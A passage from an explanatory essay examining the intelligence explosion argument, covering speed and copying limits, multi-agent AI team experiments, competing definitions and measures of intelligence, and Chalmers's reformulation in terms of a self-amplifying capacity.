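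The sum depends on several assumptions, including that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, the total is eight years. If each takes twice as much, the extra work cancels the extra speed and there is no explosion. Every doubling then takes two calendar years, as it did when people were doing the designing.

Another assumption is that the doublings can go on forever. Chalmers says the known laws of physics rule this out, but he thinks human thought is unlikely to be close to the physical limits, so the process could go a long way before it stopped. He mentions that Yudkowsky has since marked the 1996 article obsolete and doesn't endorse its argument from hardware trends.

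The least realistic assumption is that designing, manufacturing and installing a chip all speed up along with the designers' thinking. On Yudkowsky's schedule, the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes. If making and installing each new chip took three months, however fast the designers thought, speed could double at most four times a year. It could still grow sixteenfold every year, but it would never become infinite.

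Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument for a speed explosion, although the equations in Solomonoff's essay are about the number of researchers and the cost of computing. He lets *c* be the size of the computer science community, including its artificial members, with the human community counting as 1. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, and *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

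d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

The equation for *c* means that spending adds researchers, and adds more per dollar as computing gets cheaper. The equation for *x* means that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff sets *A* at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together, the equations give

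d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinitely large after a finite time. This takes about 11 years if a year's spending, at the starting price, buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, and under five years if it buys all of that capacity. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought a hundredfold increase within those 11 years was very likely.

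His model assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. One reader doubts this in the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*. Using four lists of significant advances, the reader calculated that the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the scientific community's inability to absorb so much work. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Counting entries in lists is a crude method, but the reason for the decline matters for AI. Copies that can share memories might absorb each other's results much better than human scientists do, but this would not make up for a lack of easy discoveries.

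### Steps that faster thinking can't shorten

The three months of manufacturing are an example of a general limit. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, points out that if we can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the original time goes on steps that become *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

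1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. The table shows the result for a few values.

| Share of the time that speeds up | Those steps 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose an AI research project takes ten weeks, of which researchers spend nine thinking and programming and one waiting for a computer to train an experimental model. If AI researchers that think a hundred times faster take over, they finish the nine weeks of work in about 15 hours, but the training run still takes a week. The whole project is about nine times faster, and even infinitely fast researchers would need a week to complete it.

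Yudkowsky makes a related point about chip design in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He asks how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and thinks it would be badly wrong to expect progress to fall back to its 1998 pace. Computers do only part of the engineers' work, so a change in the computers' speed changes the overall pace by less.

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of steps, but researchers can change the list. Fast researchers could use the waiting time to look for a smaller experiment that answers the same question. If they cut the training run from a week to a day, the limit in the example rises from ten times to seventy. More copies also help, because a hundred copies can run a hundred projects at once. But they would need enough chips for a hundred training runs as well as for themselves, and any project that depends on the result of another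 would have to wait for it.

Thorstad concludes that self-improvement will slow down if even one major bottleneck remains. He is right that a bottleneck prevents infinite speed, but its effect depends on the share of research time it takes up. If AI research became ten times faster and then stopped accelerating, each year would still bring a decade's progress at the old pace.

### An average programmer with a hundred years to work

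Chiang doubts that speed would achieve much even without such delays. He imagines running an AI exactly as capable as an average programmer at a hundred times normal speed for a year, which is like locking a person in a room for a century with only one programming task. If the AI wrote and debugged a thousand lines of code a day, which is very fast for a person, a century would be almost long enough for it to write Windows XP, reportedly some 45 million lines. Chiang calls that impressive but nowhere near enough. Writing a more intelligent AI would take a major research breakthrough, which an average programmer might never make.

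Chiang argues that breakthroughs come from large populations, not from individuals with a lot of time. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953 and stayed active for decades, but other people made the later major breakthroughs in DNA research, including sequencing techniques. So AI versions of Watson and Crick running at a hundred times normal speed probably wouldn't have matched the world's molecular biologists. Chiang also thinks the population has to be much larger than the research team. Only about one person in several thousand can get a PhD in physics, so developers might have to create several thousand human-equivalent AIs to get one that could. They might need close to eight billion to match the innovation of the whole human race.

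The example shows that a fast AI with average abilities isn't necessarily able to build a better one, but it is a weaker objection to the argument from copying. People have to search for talented physicists in every generation because they can't duplicate the ones they have. Developers who found one good physicist among several thousand AIs they had created would have to search only once, because they could discard the rest and make ten thousand copies of the physicist.

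Many fast copies of a very able researcher could then do much of what we would expect from a higher intelligence. Solomonoff imagined a scientific community a hundred times as large as today's producing relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, large rockets and computers in one year. Chalmers's reply to McDermott describes a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. That being could be a few hundred copied geniuses, no more intelligent than the originals, running about 158 million times faster than people, at least if their work consisted entirely of thinking. The real project also had to build reactors and enrich uranium, which would have taken more than a second however fast the geniuses thought.

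Chiang's point about variety is harder to answer. Ten thousand copies of one physicist share the same training, so they will tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. He says scientists make progress by drawing on each other's work, but a copy may find little in another copy's work that it wouldn't have thought of itself.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers have recently begun to measure how much AI systems gain from working in teams. The team members are usually agents, language models that act in a loop and use the result of each action, such as a web search, to choose the next.

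Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the second, a lead agent assigned the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth used both a lead agent and debate. The study covered 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

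On average, teams scored 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied widely. Teams with a lead agent scored 80.8% better on financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. Teams whose agents worked separately did 70% worse on a planning task set in the game Minecraft. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A team unnecessarily assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, and used up its budget on messages. Every kind of team also did somewhat worse than a single agent at repairing software. Adding agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

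Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, results improved up to seven agents and then got worse. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gains from debate peaked with fewer agents. Communication took up a growing share of the work as agents were added. They predict from a fitted curve that a team of ten would need about 157 turns of reasoning, compared with about seven for one agent. They conclude that with more than three or four agents on a fixed budget, each has too little left for its own reasoning.

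The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it also limits what we can infer about copying. A team of four had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself, and an attempt used only about 4,800 tokens on average. The experiments therefore measured what is lost by dividing up a small piece of work. Making ten copies and buying ten times as many chips is a different situation, especially if the work lasts for months.

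*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for teams built from a single model. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents, and Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on logical reasoning fell by 27.45% between one agent and eight. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that anyone who proposes using a team of agents to serve users bears the burden of proof.

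Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested Chiang's worry about variety more directly, using teams of up to thirty copies. Each copy answered a question, read the other copies' answers and then revised its own twice. To work out how many independent opinions a team was worth, they used a formula from survey statistics. If *N* copies give answers with a correlation of ρ, the effective size of the team is

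*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

Thirty uncorrelated copies count as thirty independent copies, but at a correlation of 0.85 they count as about 1.2, and adding more hardly changes this. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that this effective number had a ceiling of about 1.2 when copies of a small open model debated hard multiple-choice questions. On difficult arithmetic problems, the ceiling was about 1.8 when the copies debated, but thirty copies reached an effective number of about six when each reconsidered only its own answer.

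Low variety isn't necessarily bad, since copies that all answer correctly will agree. But the copies also tended to get the same questions right and wrong, and by this measure too, adding more copies soon stopped helping. In another condition, each copy read answers to other questions instead of its teammates' answers. On the arithmetic problems, this worked about as well as having each copy reconsider its own answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the improvement people usually attribute to debate between identical copies comes from each copy reconsidering its answer, not from anything the other copies contribute.

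Mixing different models helped. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that two diverse agents using small open models, with seven or eight billion weights, could match or beat sixteen identical ones. Giving agents different personas through their instructions also helped, raising accuracy from 75.4% to 85.7% in eight-agent debates on school mathematics problems. But variety didn't make up for weaker ability when Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models under a lead agent. Those teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model.

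These results support Chiang's view that a crowd of identical minds is much less useful than you would expect from its size, at least when they all work on the same question. They give less support to his estimate that it might take billions of minds, because using a few different models or sets of instructions restored some of the variety. The agents also communicated only in text. Solomonoff thought the parts of one large machine would cooperate far better than separate people do, because they could share their internal concepts directly. Kim and colleagues also say that models exchanging internal signals instead of words might behave differently as teams grow.

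Copies are more useful when their answers can be checked by some means other than a vote among them. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of finding a proof, and a computer can check proofs. If the attempts are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one of thirty copies succeeds, even though a vote among them would almost always go wrong. The chance is lower if the attempts are correlated, but one success is still enough. Copies can also work on different questions, so it matters less if they think alike. For example, a company with a thousand bugs can give each copy a different one to fix.

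### How much copying can establish

We can measure the benefits of copying in hours of work, finished tasks and calendar time. If an AI can do the job of one competent research engineer, and its developer can run ten thousand copies at ten times human speed, the developer has the equivalent of 100,000 engineers. This calculation doesn't depend on what intelligence is or whether machines have it. It also applies to an AI that can do only part of the job, although the people doing the rest would then limit the overall speed.

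A human-level AI would therefore add far more to research than one more researcher, provided that the copies were cheap enough to run. Even someone who thinks "intelligence" is a hopelessly confused idea can accept this. But it doesn't give us AI+, because Chalmers's definitions don't count greater speed as greater intelligence. To produce AI+, the copies would have to discover how to build a system more capable than themselves. Having 100,000 engineers makes that discovery more likely if it depends on a great deal of competent work, but helps much less if it depends on an idea that none of the copies would ever have.

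## The objection that nobody can say what intelligence is

Counting copies and hours of work avoids the word "intelligence", but the rest of the argument depends on it. In it, AI+ is more intelligent than any person, and each later system is more intelligent than its maker. Chalmers admits that these claims make sense only if intelligence exists and we can compare systems by it. Critics raise four objections to this assumption: nobody has defined intelligence, the word covers many separate abilities, a mind is intelligent only in a particular body and culture, and nobody can rank minds on a single scale. People often treat these as one objection, but an answer to one may not answer another.

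### A word without a definition

In a talk published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski complained that "general intelligence" can, depending on the context, mean humanlike reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of human behaviour, proficiency with language or the ability to make correct predictions. He argued that since we can define intelligence only by pointing to ourselves, we don't know that it is a quantity anyone could maximise. He said human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, and joked that anything much smarter might be crippled by existential despair.

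The lack of a definition matters most if "intelligent" changes meaning partway through the argument. Suppose a company builds a machine that makes better predictions than any person and calls it more intelligent than any person. Good's next step requires a machine that is better at designing machines. If "intelligent" means accurate prediction in one premise and skilful design in the next, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true.

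A separate worry is that a mind of a given size might have to give up some imagination to gain some concentration, which would leave no single direction to improve it in. But this trade-off may disappear when the builder can spend more on a larger mind, since data centres have no size limit like the one the birth canal places on human brains.

According to *Defining Intelligence*, psychologists also disagree about what human intelligence is, but they broadly agree that it is a psychological construct, something unobservable that researchers infer from behaviour. It can still be real, since scientists infer many things they can't observe. But what looks like one construct may turn out to be several things.

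Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a phenomenon can be regular long before anyone understands it. Thousands of years ago nobody knew what fire was, but it burned in much the same way in many places. That regularity was a clue that there was something to understand, which turned out to involve chemical energy. They see a similar clue in the human brain. Roughly the same genes that produced brains able to chip handaxes also produced the brains that invented nuclear reactors, and humans didn't have to evolve a brain region for building reactors first. But a bee's brain is specialised for hives and can't build dams.

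The explanatory page *General intelligence* uses that term for whatever lets people learn so many subjects they have no instincts for. It adds that people aren't perfectly general, since we find walking easier to learn than calculus, although calculus is objectively the easier problem.

The comparison with fire is a good answer to anyone who thinks we must define a thing before we can investigate it. But it doesn't show that intelligence is a single thing or that it comes in amounts. People can group different things under one name, as they did when they counted the planets among the stars because they looked alike. Yudkowsky and Soares say their book's case for the danger of superintelligence doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand intelligence, so they don't need the comparison to show either point.

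The blogger Scott Alexander defends the word "intelligence" more directly in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He thinks concepts are bundles of useful correlations. When we say the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, we mean he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and many other things. We don't need a definition of strength, because these claims will almost certainly be true or false together. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, if one is the better boxer and the other lifts more. Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but it may make no sense to ask whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

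Alexander then describes a "strength explosion" in which somebody puts steroids in a box with a very tight lid, so anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger still. This isn't mysterious, even though "strength" is a fuzzy word, and he thinks the same is true of machines intelligent enough to design better chips.

This refutes the claim that an intelligence explosion is meaningless because intelligence has no exact definition. It helps less with the individual steps of Chalmers's argument. Comparing a machine with a maker it outperforms by 10% is more like comparing Schwarzenegger with Tyson than comparing Tyson with a grandmother. The new machine may be better at some things and worse at others, and we can't use an ordinary fuzzy concept to decide whether it is an improvement. The comparison could become easy again after fifty steps, but only if the gains had added up. Alexander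 says he has shown only that an explosion is a coherent idea, not that it will happen.

### The general factor and the case for many abilities

Alexander's defence works only if intellectual abilities are correlated. By his own account, people would have to give up the concept of strength if arm strength turned out to have nothing to do with grip strength or winning fights.

People who are good at one kind of intellectual task tend to be good at others. Psychologists measure this with correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. That is close to the correlation of 0.76 between people's left-hand and right-hand grip strength.

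*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) traces the earliest theory of such correlations to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who proposed in 1904 that every test draws on a general factor and on abilities specific to that test. In symbols, a person's score on test *i* is

score*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢg* + *sᵢ*,

where *g* is the general factor, *sᵢ* is the specific part, and the loading λ*ᵢ* is the extent to which the test depends on *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated and we put the scores in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For instance, if vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7 and visual puzzles 0.6, then vocabulary should correlate at 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with puzzles, and arithmetic should correlate at 0.42 with puzzles. Researchers start from the correlations and work back to the loadings.

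On this account, one person is more intelligent than another if they have more *g*. But researchers estimate *g* from differences between people, so it only shows where someone stands within a population. IQ scores work the same way, with the average set at 100 and 15 points to each standard deviation. Someone with an IQ of 120 doesn't have 20% more of anything than someone with an IQ of 100. The person with an IQ of 300 in Chiang's example would be more than 13 standard deviations above average, where there has never been anyone to compare them with. The proportionality thesis requires a scale on which 10% more intelligence means something beyond the human range, and *g* doesn't provide one.

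Other psychologists preferred a list of abilities to a single factor. Louis Thurstone identified seven "primary mental abilities" in 1938. Howard Gardner later separated linguistic, spatial, musical, bodily and interpersonal intelligence, among others. The philosopher David Pearce, in an extract published by Qualia Computing as *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2016), calls intelligence a folk concept and *g* a statistical artefact of culture-bound tests. Thorstad also lists Chris Nunn and Jesse Prinz, two of Chalmers's commentators, among those who doubt the concept of general intelligence. However, Chalmers's replies to their papers address an argument about culture and one about whether we live in a simulation.

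Even a correlation as high as 0.72 could be an artefact, because a general factor can appear without any general ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. If the mind had 100 small, unrelated skills and each test used 50 of them, picked at random, any two tests would share about 25 skills, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5. A researcher who applied Spearman's method would find a strong general factor, but nobody could strengthen that factor directly, because only the 100 skills would exist.

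The objection is more troubling for machines than for people. Alexander attributes the correlations between human abilities partly to common causes, such as good schooling, good health and a larger brain, which each help with many tasks. Machine abilities need not share those causes, and Chalmers accepts that correlations found in people may not hold for artificial systems. If abilities can vary independently, developers could improve one enormously without improving the others. Even in people the correlations are imperfect. Alexander mentions that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, which is high but no higher than the scores of many people who aren't champions at anything.

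### Minds that don't fit on one line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe general intelligence by how many kinds of goal a system can reach using information, and in how many kinds of environment. They don't deny that it exists, but they argue that there are too many possible goals and environments for anyone to list and weight them all without making arbitrary choices. One formula might give a system a general intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible formula might give it a very different score. They also point out that any talk of exponential growth assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

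They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike the human one. It might be far better than people in some areas and worse in others, and might combine a brilliant insight with a mistake that hardly any person would make. So a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that people lack it. A high IQ score also doesn't prove that a language model has the abilities that usually go with such a score in a person.

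The same difficulty arises in comparing animals. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in The New Atlantis, says that if intelligence were a single dimension, we should be able to rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. He says there is no scientific evidence for any such ranking.

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that supplies the weights. They treat a mind as an agent that receives observations and rewards from an environment and chooses what to do next. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

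Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could produce. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

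"More intelligent" then means earning more reward across all these environments, with the simple ones counting most. The definition applies equally to people, octopuses and programs. It also separates intelligence from speed. The environment waits for the agent to act, so a copy that runs a hundred times faster gets the same score. Hutter's response to Chalmers, *Can intelligence explode?* (2012), likewise treats a speed explosion separately from an intelligence explosion.

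Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, or more precisely on the reference machine that runs it, and Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't specify which machine to use.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.3 in the card game, while agent B earns 0.4 and 0.8. On one reference machine, the maze takes 10 bits and the card game takes 13, so the maze counts eight times as much. With a weight of 1 for the card game, A scores 8 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 7.5 and B scores 8 × 0.4 + 0.8 = 4. On another machine the lengths are swapped, and B wins by 6.8 to 3.3.

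A program written for one reference machine will run on another if we add a translator, so the two values of *K* never differ by more than the length of a translator. But a difference of only 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. The choice of reference machine therefore has the same effect as the choice of formula in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's example.

Universal intelligence also has a maximum. Its weights add up to at most 1 and no reward can exceed 1, so no agent can score above 1. An agent that scored 0.2 could never become more than five times as intelligent by this measure, even if its successors could do things nobody had thought possible. Here too, the same machines would explode on one scale and level off on another.

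Daniel Dennett complained in his commentary on Chalmers that any measure people devised would be too human-centred. Chalmers replied in 2012 that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion by that measure would still matter a great deal. This reasonably answers Dennett, but it gives no way to choose between two measures that both reflect human concerns and rank the same machines differently.

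We don't need weights, however, if one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, because it will then score higher on any sensible formula. Good's ultraintelligent machine meets this condition, since he defines it as surpassing people in all their intellectual activities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept that such a machine would be more intelligent than we are, but they think it unlikely because they expect people to keep an advantage somewhere for as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. A machine that beat every expert at 95 tasks out of 100 and lost to a child at the other five wouldn't meet Good's definition, and whether it was AI+ would depend on the weights. It could still transform AI research if those five tasks were irrelevant to that research.

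### Intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet, creator of the neural-network library Keras, objected in a 2017 essay that intelligence always belongs to a larger system. He criticized defenders of the intelligence explosion for imagining a "brain in jar" that can be made more intelligent without changing its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company don't acquire language. Ten thousand years ago, even the most gifted person would have grown up illiterate and learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words. Chollet thought that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, so improving only the brain would achieve as little as speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory.

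In a talk summarised in the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly called it a fallacy to think that intelligence happens entirely inside the brain. She also considered it a fallacy to describe intelligence "purely", apart from the limitations and goals of a particular creature. Human learning, for instance, depends on curiosity and on habits such as watching where other people look.

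If this is right, a better mind may be only a slightly better researcher. Scientists owe much of their effectiveness to their laboratories, the literature and their colleagues, so a successor with the same surroundings would gain little from a still better mind. Each generation could then be more intelligent than the last while the total improvement remained small.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Chollet had argued from the "no free lunch" theorem that general intelligence doesn't exist. According to this theorem, no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. To see why, suppose that every possible sequence of coin flips is equally likely. Even after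 a thousand heads in a row, the next flip is as likely to be tails as heads, so nobody can do better than guess.

Yudkowsky replied that we don't live in a world like that, because our future usually resembles our past. In such a world some methods are more general than others. He gives the example of Laplace's rule for a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at

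(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about 67%. A rule that always predicts heads with 73% probability works well only for a coin with that bias, whereas Laplace's rule can estimate the bias of any coin. A person can also spot patterns that Laplace's rule misses. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a probability of about a third for heads, but a person can predict each flip almost perfectly. Yudkowsky thinks people can solve a much broader range of problems than octopuses can in the same sense, and that this is why people have walked on the Moon.

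As for bodies and upbringing, he agrees that any mind needs some experience to become good at something, but not that it must need a lot. He cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go only by playing against itself and surpassed all human players in three days. He also asks why Chollet's argument doesn't prove that people can't be much more intelligent than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their bodies and surroundings too, yet a large difference in intelligence between the two species is possible.

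Chollet argued that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over their circumstances, as they would if brains mattered so much. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains are nearly the same, so the differences between people are very weak evidence about what a much larger or faster brain could do.

He is right that dependence on surroundings doesn't limit intelligence to just above the human level. But Go is an unusually favourable example. Its rules are so simple that a computer can play millions of games without doing anything in the outside world, whereas a chemist has to wait for a reaction to finish. The need for experience could slow some kinds of research very little and others a great deal. Yudkowsky himself guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, their field might progress only fifty times faster.

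Three other commentators feared that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that if these things are necessary for intelligence, builders can include them. They could put an AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings as well as its brain. Culture has turned out to be less of an obstacle than it seemed. In 2017 Chollet could fairly describe existing AI systems as specialised in extremely narrow tasks, but developers have since trained language models on a large part of what people have written down.

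In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew to begin with, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks are from those it has already met. He proposed measuring this with visual puzzles, in which the system has to work out each puzzle's rule from a few examples. Thorstad mentions Chollet's definition as one way to quantify intelligence.

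Suppose two programs have the same built-in knowledge and both learn to win 80% of their games at an unfamiliar board game, one after 10,000 practice games and the other after 100. They are equally skilled, but the second is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. It wouldn't be more intelligent if its programmers had given it a winning strategy. AlphaGo Zero plays better than any person but needed far more games than a person could play in a lifetime, so it isn't obviously more intelligent than a human master.

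A ratio makes sense on this account, since one system can need half as much practice as another. The ratio still depends on which tasks we include, so the difficulty about weights remains. Efficient learning also may not be what matters for recursive self-improvement. A system that learned slowly but had practised on millions of programming problems might be better at improving AI than one that learned quickly but had practised on a hundred. The same machine could then count as AI+ by what it can do but not by how efficiently it learned to do it.

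### The argument without the word "intelligence"

Chalmers offered a second version of his argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires:

- a self-amplifying capacity *G*, which is an ability whose increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it;
- that people can create systems with more *G* than they have themselves;
- a capacity *H* that we care about, which we can always raise by raising *G* enough.

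If all this is true, then *G* will explode unless a defeater prevents it, and *H* will explode with it. In the original argument, intelligence was both *G* and *H*. Chalmers suggests that *G* could be programming ability and *H* could be some particular kind of reasoning.

We can measure programming ability by the longest job, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a system can finish correctly by itself. Suppose the people who build the first system score 100. Let a builder's *G*′ be the highest score of any system it could build. If these people have a *G*′ of 125, they can build a system, AI(1), that scores 125.

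What happens next depends on the requirement that *G*′ rises at least in proportion to *G*. For any two systems *a* and *b* in the series, if *G*(*a*) is greater than *G*(*b*), then

*G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*).

AI(1) has 1.25 times as much *G* as people do, so its *G*′ must be at least 1.25 times as high as theirs, or about 156. It can therefore build an AI(2) that scores 156, which can build an AI(3) that scores 195. After *n* generations the score is at least 100 × 1.25ⁿ. By the 21st generation it has passed 10,000, which is 100 times the human score.

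An ability can amplify itself without being of any interest. A program could do nothing but write a copy of itself that is 25% longer, padded with zeros. If *G* is length, this program and its descendants satisfy the inequality until they run out of storage. But nobody wants longer programs for their own sake, so the argument also needs *H*.

Let *H* be scientific reasoning, measured by the number of puzzling experimental results a system can correctly explain in a month, with people again scoring 100. Chalmers requires only that for every level of *H*, some level of *G* guarantees it. *H* doesn't have to rise in proportion to *G*. The table shows three ways *H* might depend on *G*. In the first, *H* grows as the two-thirds power of *G*, so a thousandfold rise in *G* brings a hundredfold rise in *H*, a ratio Chalmers uses as an illustration. In the second, *H* gains 50 points each time *G*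 grows tenfold. In the third, *H* rises at first but can never pass 1,000.

| Generation | Programming ability (*G*) | *H*, two-thirds power | *H*, 50 points per tenfold rise | *H*, ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 931 | 443 | 148 | 509 |
| 21 | 10,842 | 2,274 | 202 | 923 |
| 31 | 100,974 | 10,065 | 250 | 991 |

With the two-thirds power, scientific reasoning has improved a hundredfold by the 31st generation. With 50 points for each tenfold rise, scientific reasoning also passes every level eventually, so Chalmers's condition holds, but a hundredfold improvement takes 2,044 generations. Chalmers can still say that *H* will explode eventually, but the explosion would be too slow for anyone to notice. With the ceiling, the condition fails because scientific reasoning never improves even tenfold, while programming ability grows without limit. This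 could happen if the remaining results were impossible to explain without new experiments, however good the programmer.

The connection between *G* and *H* can also be indirect. A superb programmer who is a poor scientist may still be able to write a program that is a good scientist. Chalmers therefore says it is enough if *G* correlates with the ability to create systems that have *H*. In his example, skill at design probably won't make the designer happy, but it might help the designer to create happy systems, either as its successors or as a sideline. The designer would have to want to create such systems, and would need some way to recognise a good scientist or a happy system.

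In Rationally Speaking (2009), Pigliucci complained that the early form of this argument, in Chalmers's talk, connected an unspecified quantity *G* to an unspecified set of abilities by an unspecified mathematical function. The published version defines both connections and suggests what *G* and *H* could be. It doesn't prove that programming ability amplifies itself, which Chalmers calls only "not unreasonable". Anyone who wants to use the argument must still propose a *G* and produce evidence for it.

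### Which objections the new version answers

Cegłowski's complaint about definitions no longer applies. We don't need to agree on what intelligence is to measure how long a programming job a system can do, just as a weightlifting judge doesn't need a theory of strength. A word can also no longer change its meaning partway through the argument, because programming and scientific reasoning now have different letters, and anyone who infers one from the other has to justify the inference.

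It also doesn't matter whether the mind has seven abilities or a hundred, as long as one of them amplifies itself. Thurstone and Gardner could accept the argument for programming ability and still doubt that musical or social ability would improve with it. Their doubt would then be about *H*, and it could be correct for some abilities but not others.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection has less force against a single capacity than against intelligence as a whole. We can order systems by the longest programming job they can do even if we can't order them by general intelligence. But programming is a mixture of skills. One system may be better at finding bugs and another at designing large programs, so their order could depend on which jobs we choose. We can avoid this by choosing a narrower *G*, such as the ability to reduce the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss. It would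 have a natural scale, since everyone can agree on what halving the compute means. But the narrower we make *G*, the less reason we have to assume that other capacities will increase with it.

Chollet's objection still applies in these terms, but it becomes a testable claim. If most of a programmer's effectiveness depends on its surroundings, *G*′ will rise more slowly than *G*. In the example, AI(1) might score 125 but be able to build a system that scores only 140, not 156, because the chips, data and backlog of experiments haven't changed. A 25% gain in programming ability would then increase the ability to build programmers by only 12%, from 125 to 140. There would still be progress, but *G* wouldn't be a self-amplifying capacity. Chalmers can assume that each generation also gets better surroundings, but somebody has to supply them, which takes time and money.

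The four objections leave two factual questions. The first is whether any capacity *G* amplifies itself for long enough to matter. Researchers would have to compare what successive systems can build, since a series of better and better programmers could have come from spending more on each one. The second is how closely, if at all, the things we care about follow *G*. The useful evidence would come from abilities that developers weren't trying to improve, because a system trained in both programming and chemistry could get better at both without either helping the other. The answer could easily be yes to the first question and no to the second, since a capacity narrow enough to amplify itself might barely improve scientific reasoning.

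## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

Even if programming ability amplifies itself, other abilities that people care about may not improve with it. Hundreds of language models now have scores on many of the same tests, so researchers can look for a connection.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied the methods psychologists use to find the general factor in people. From only 29 models, they identified three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These overlapped a good deal. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning.

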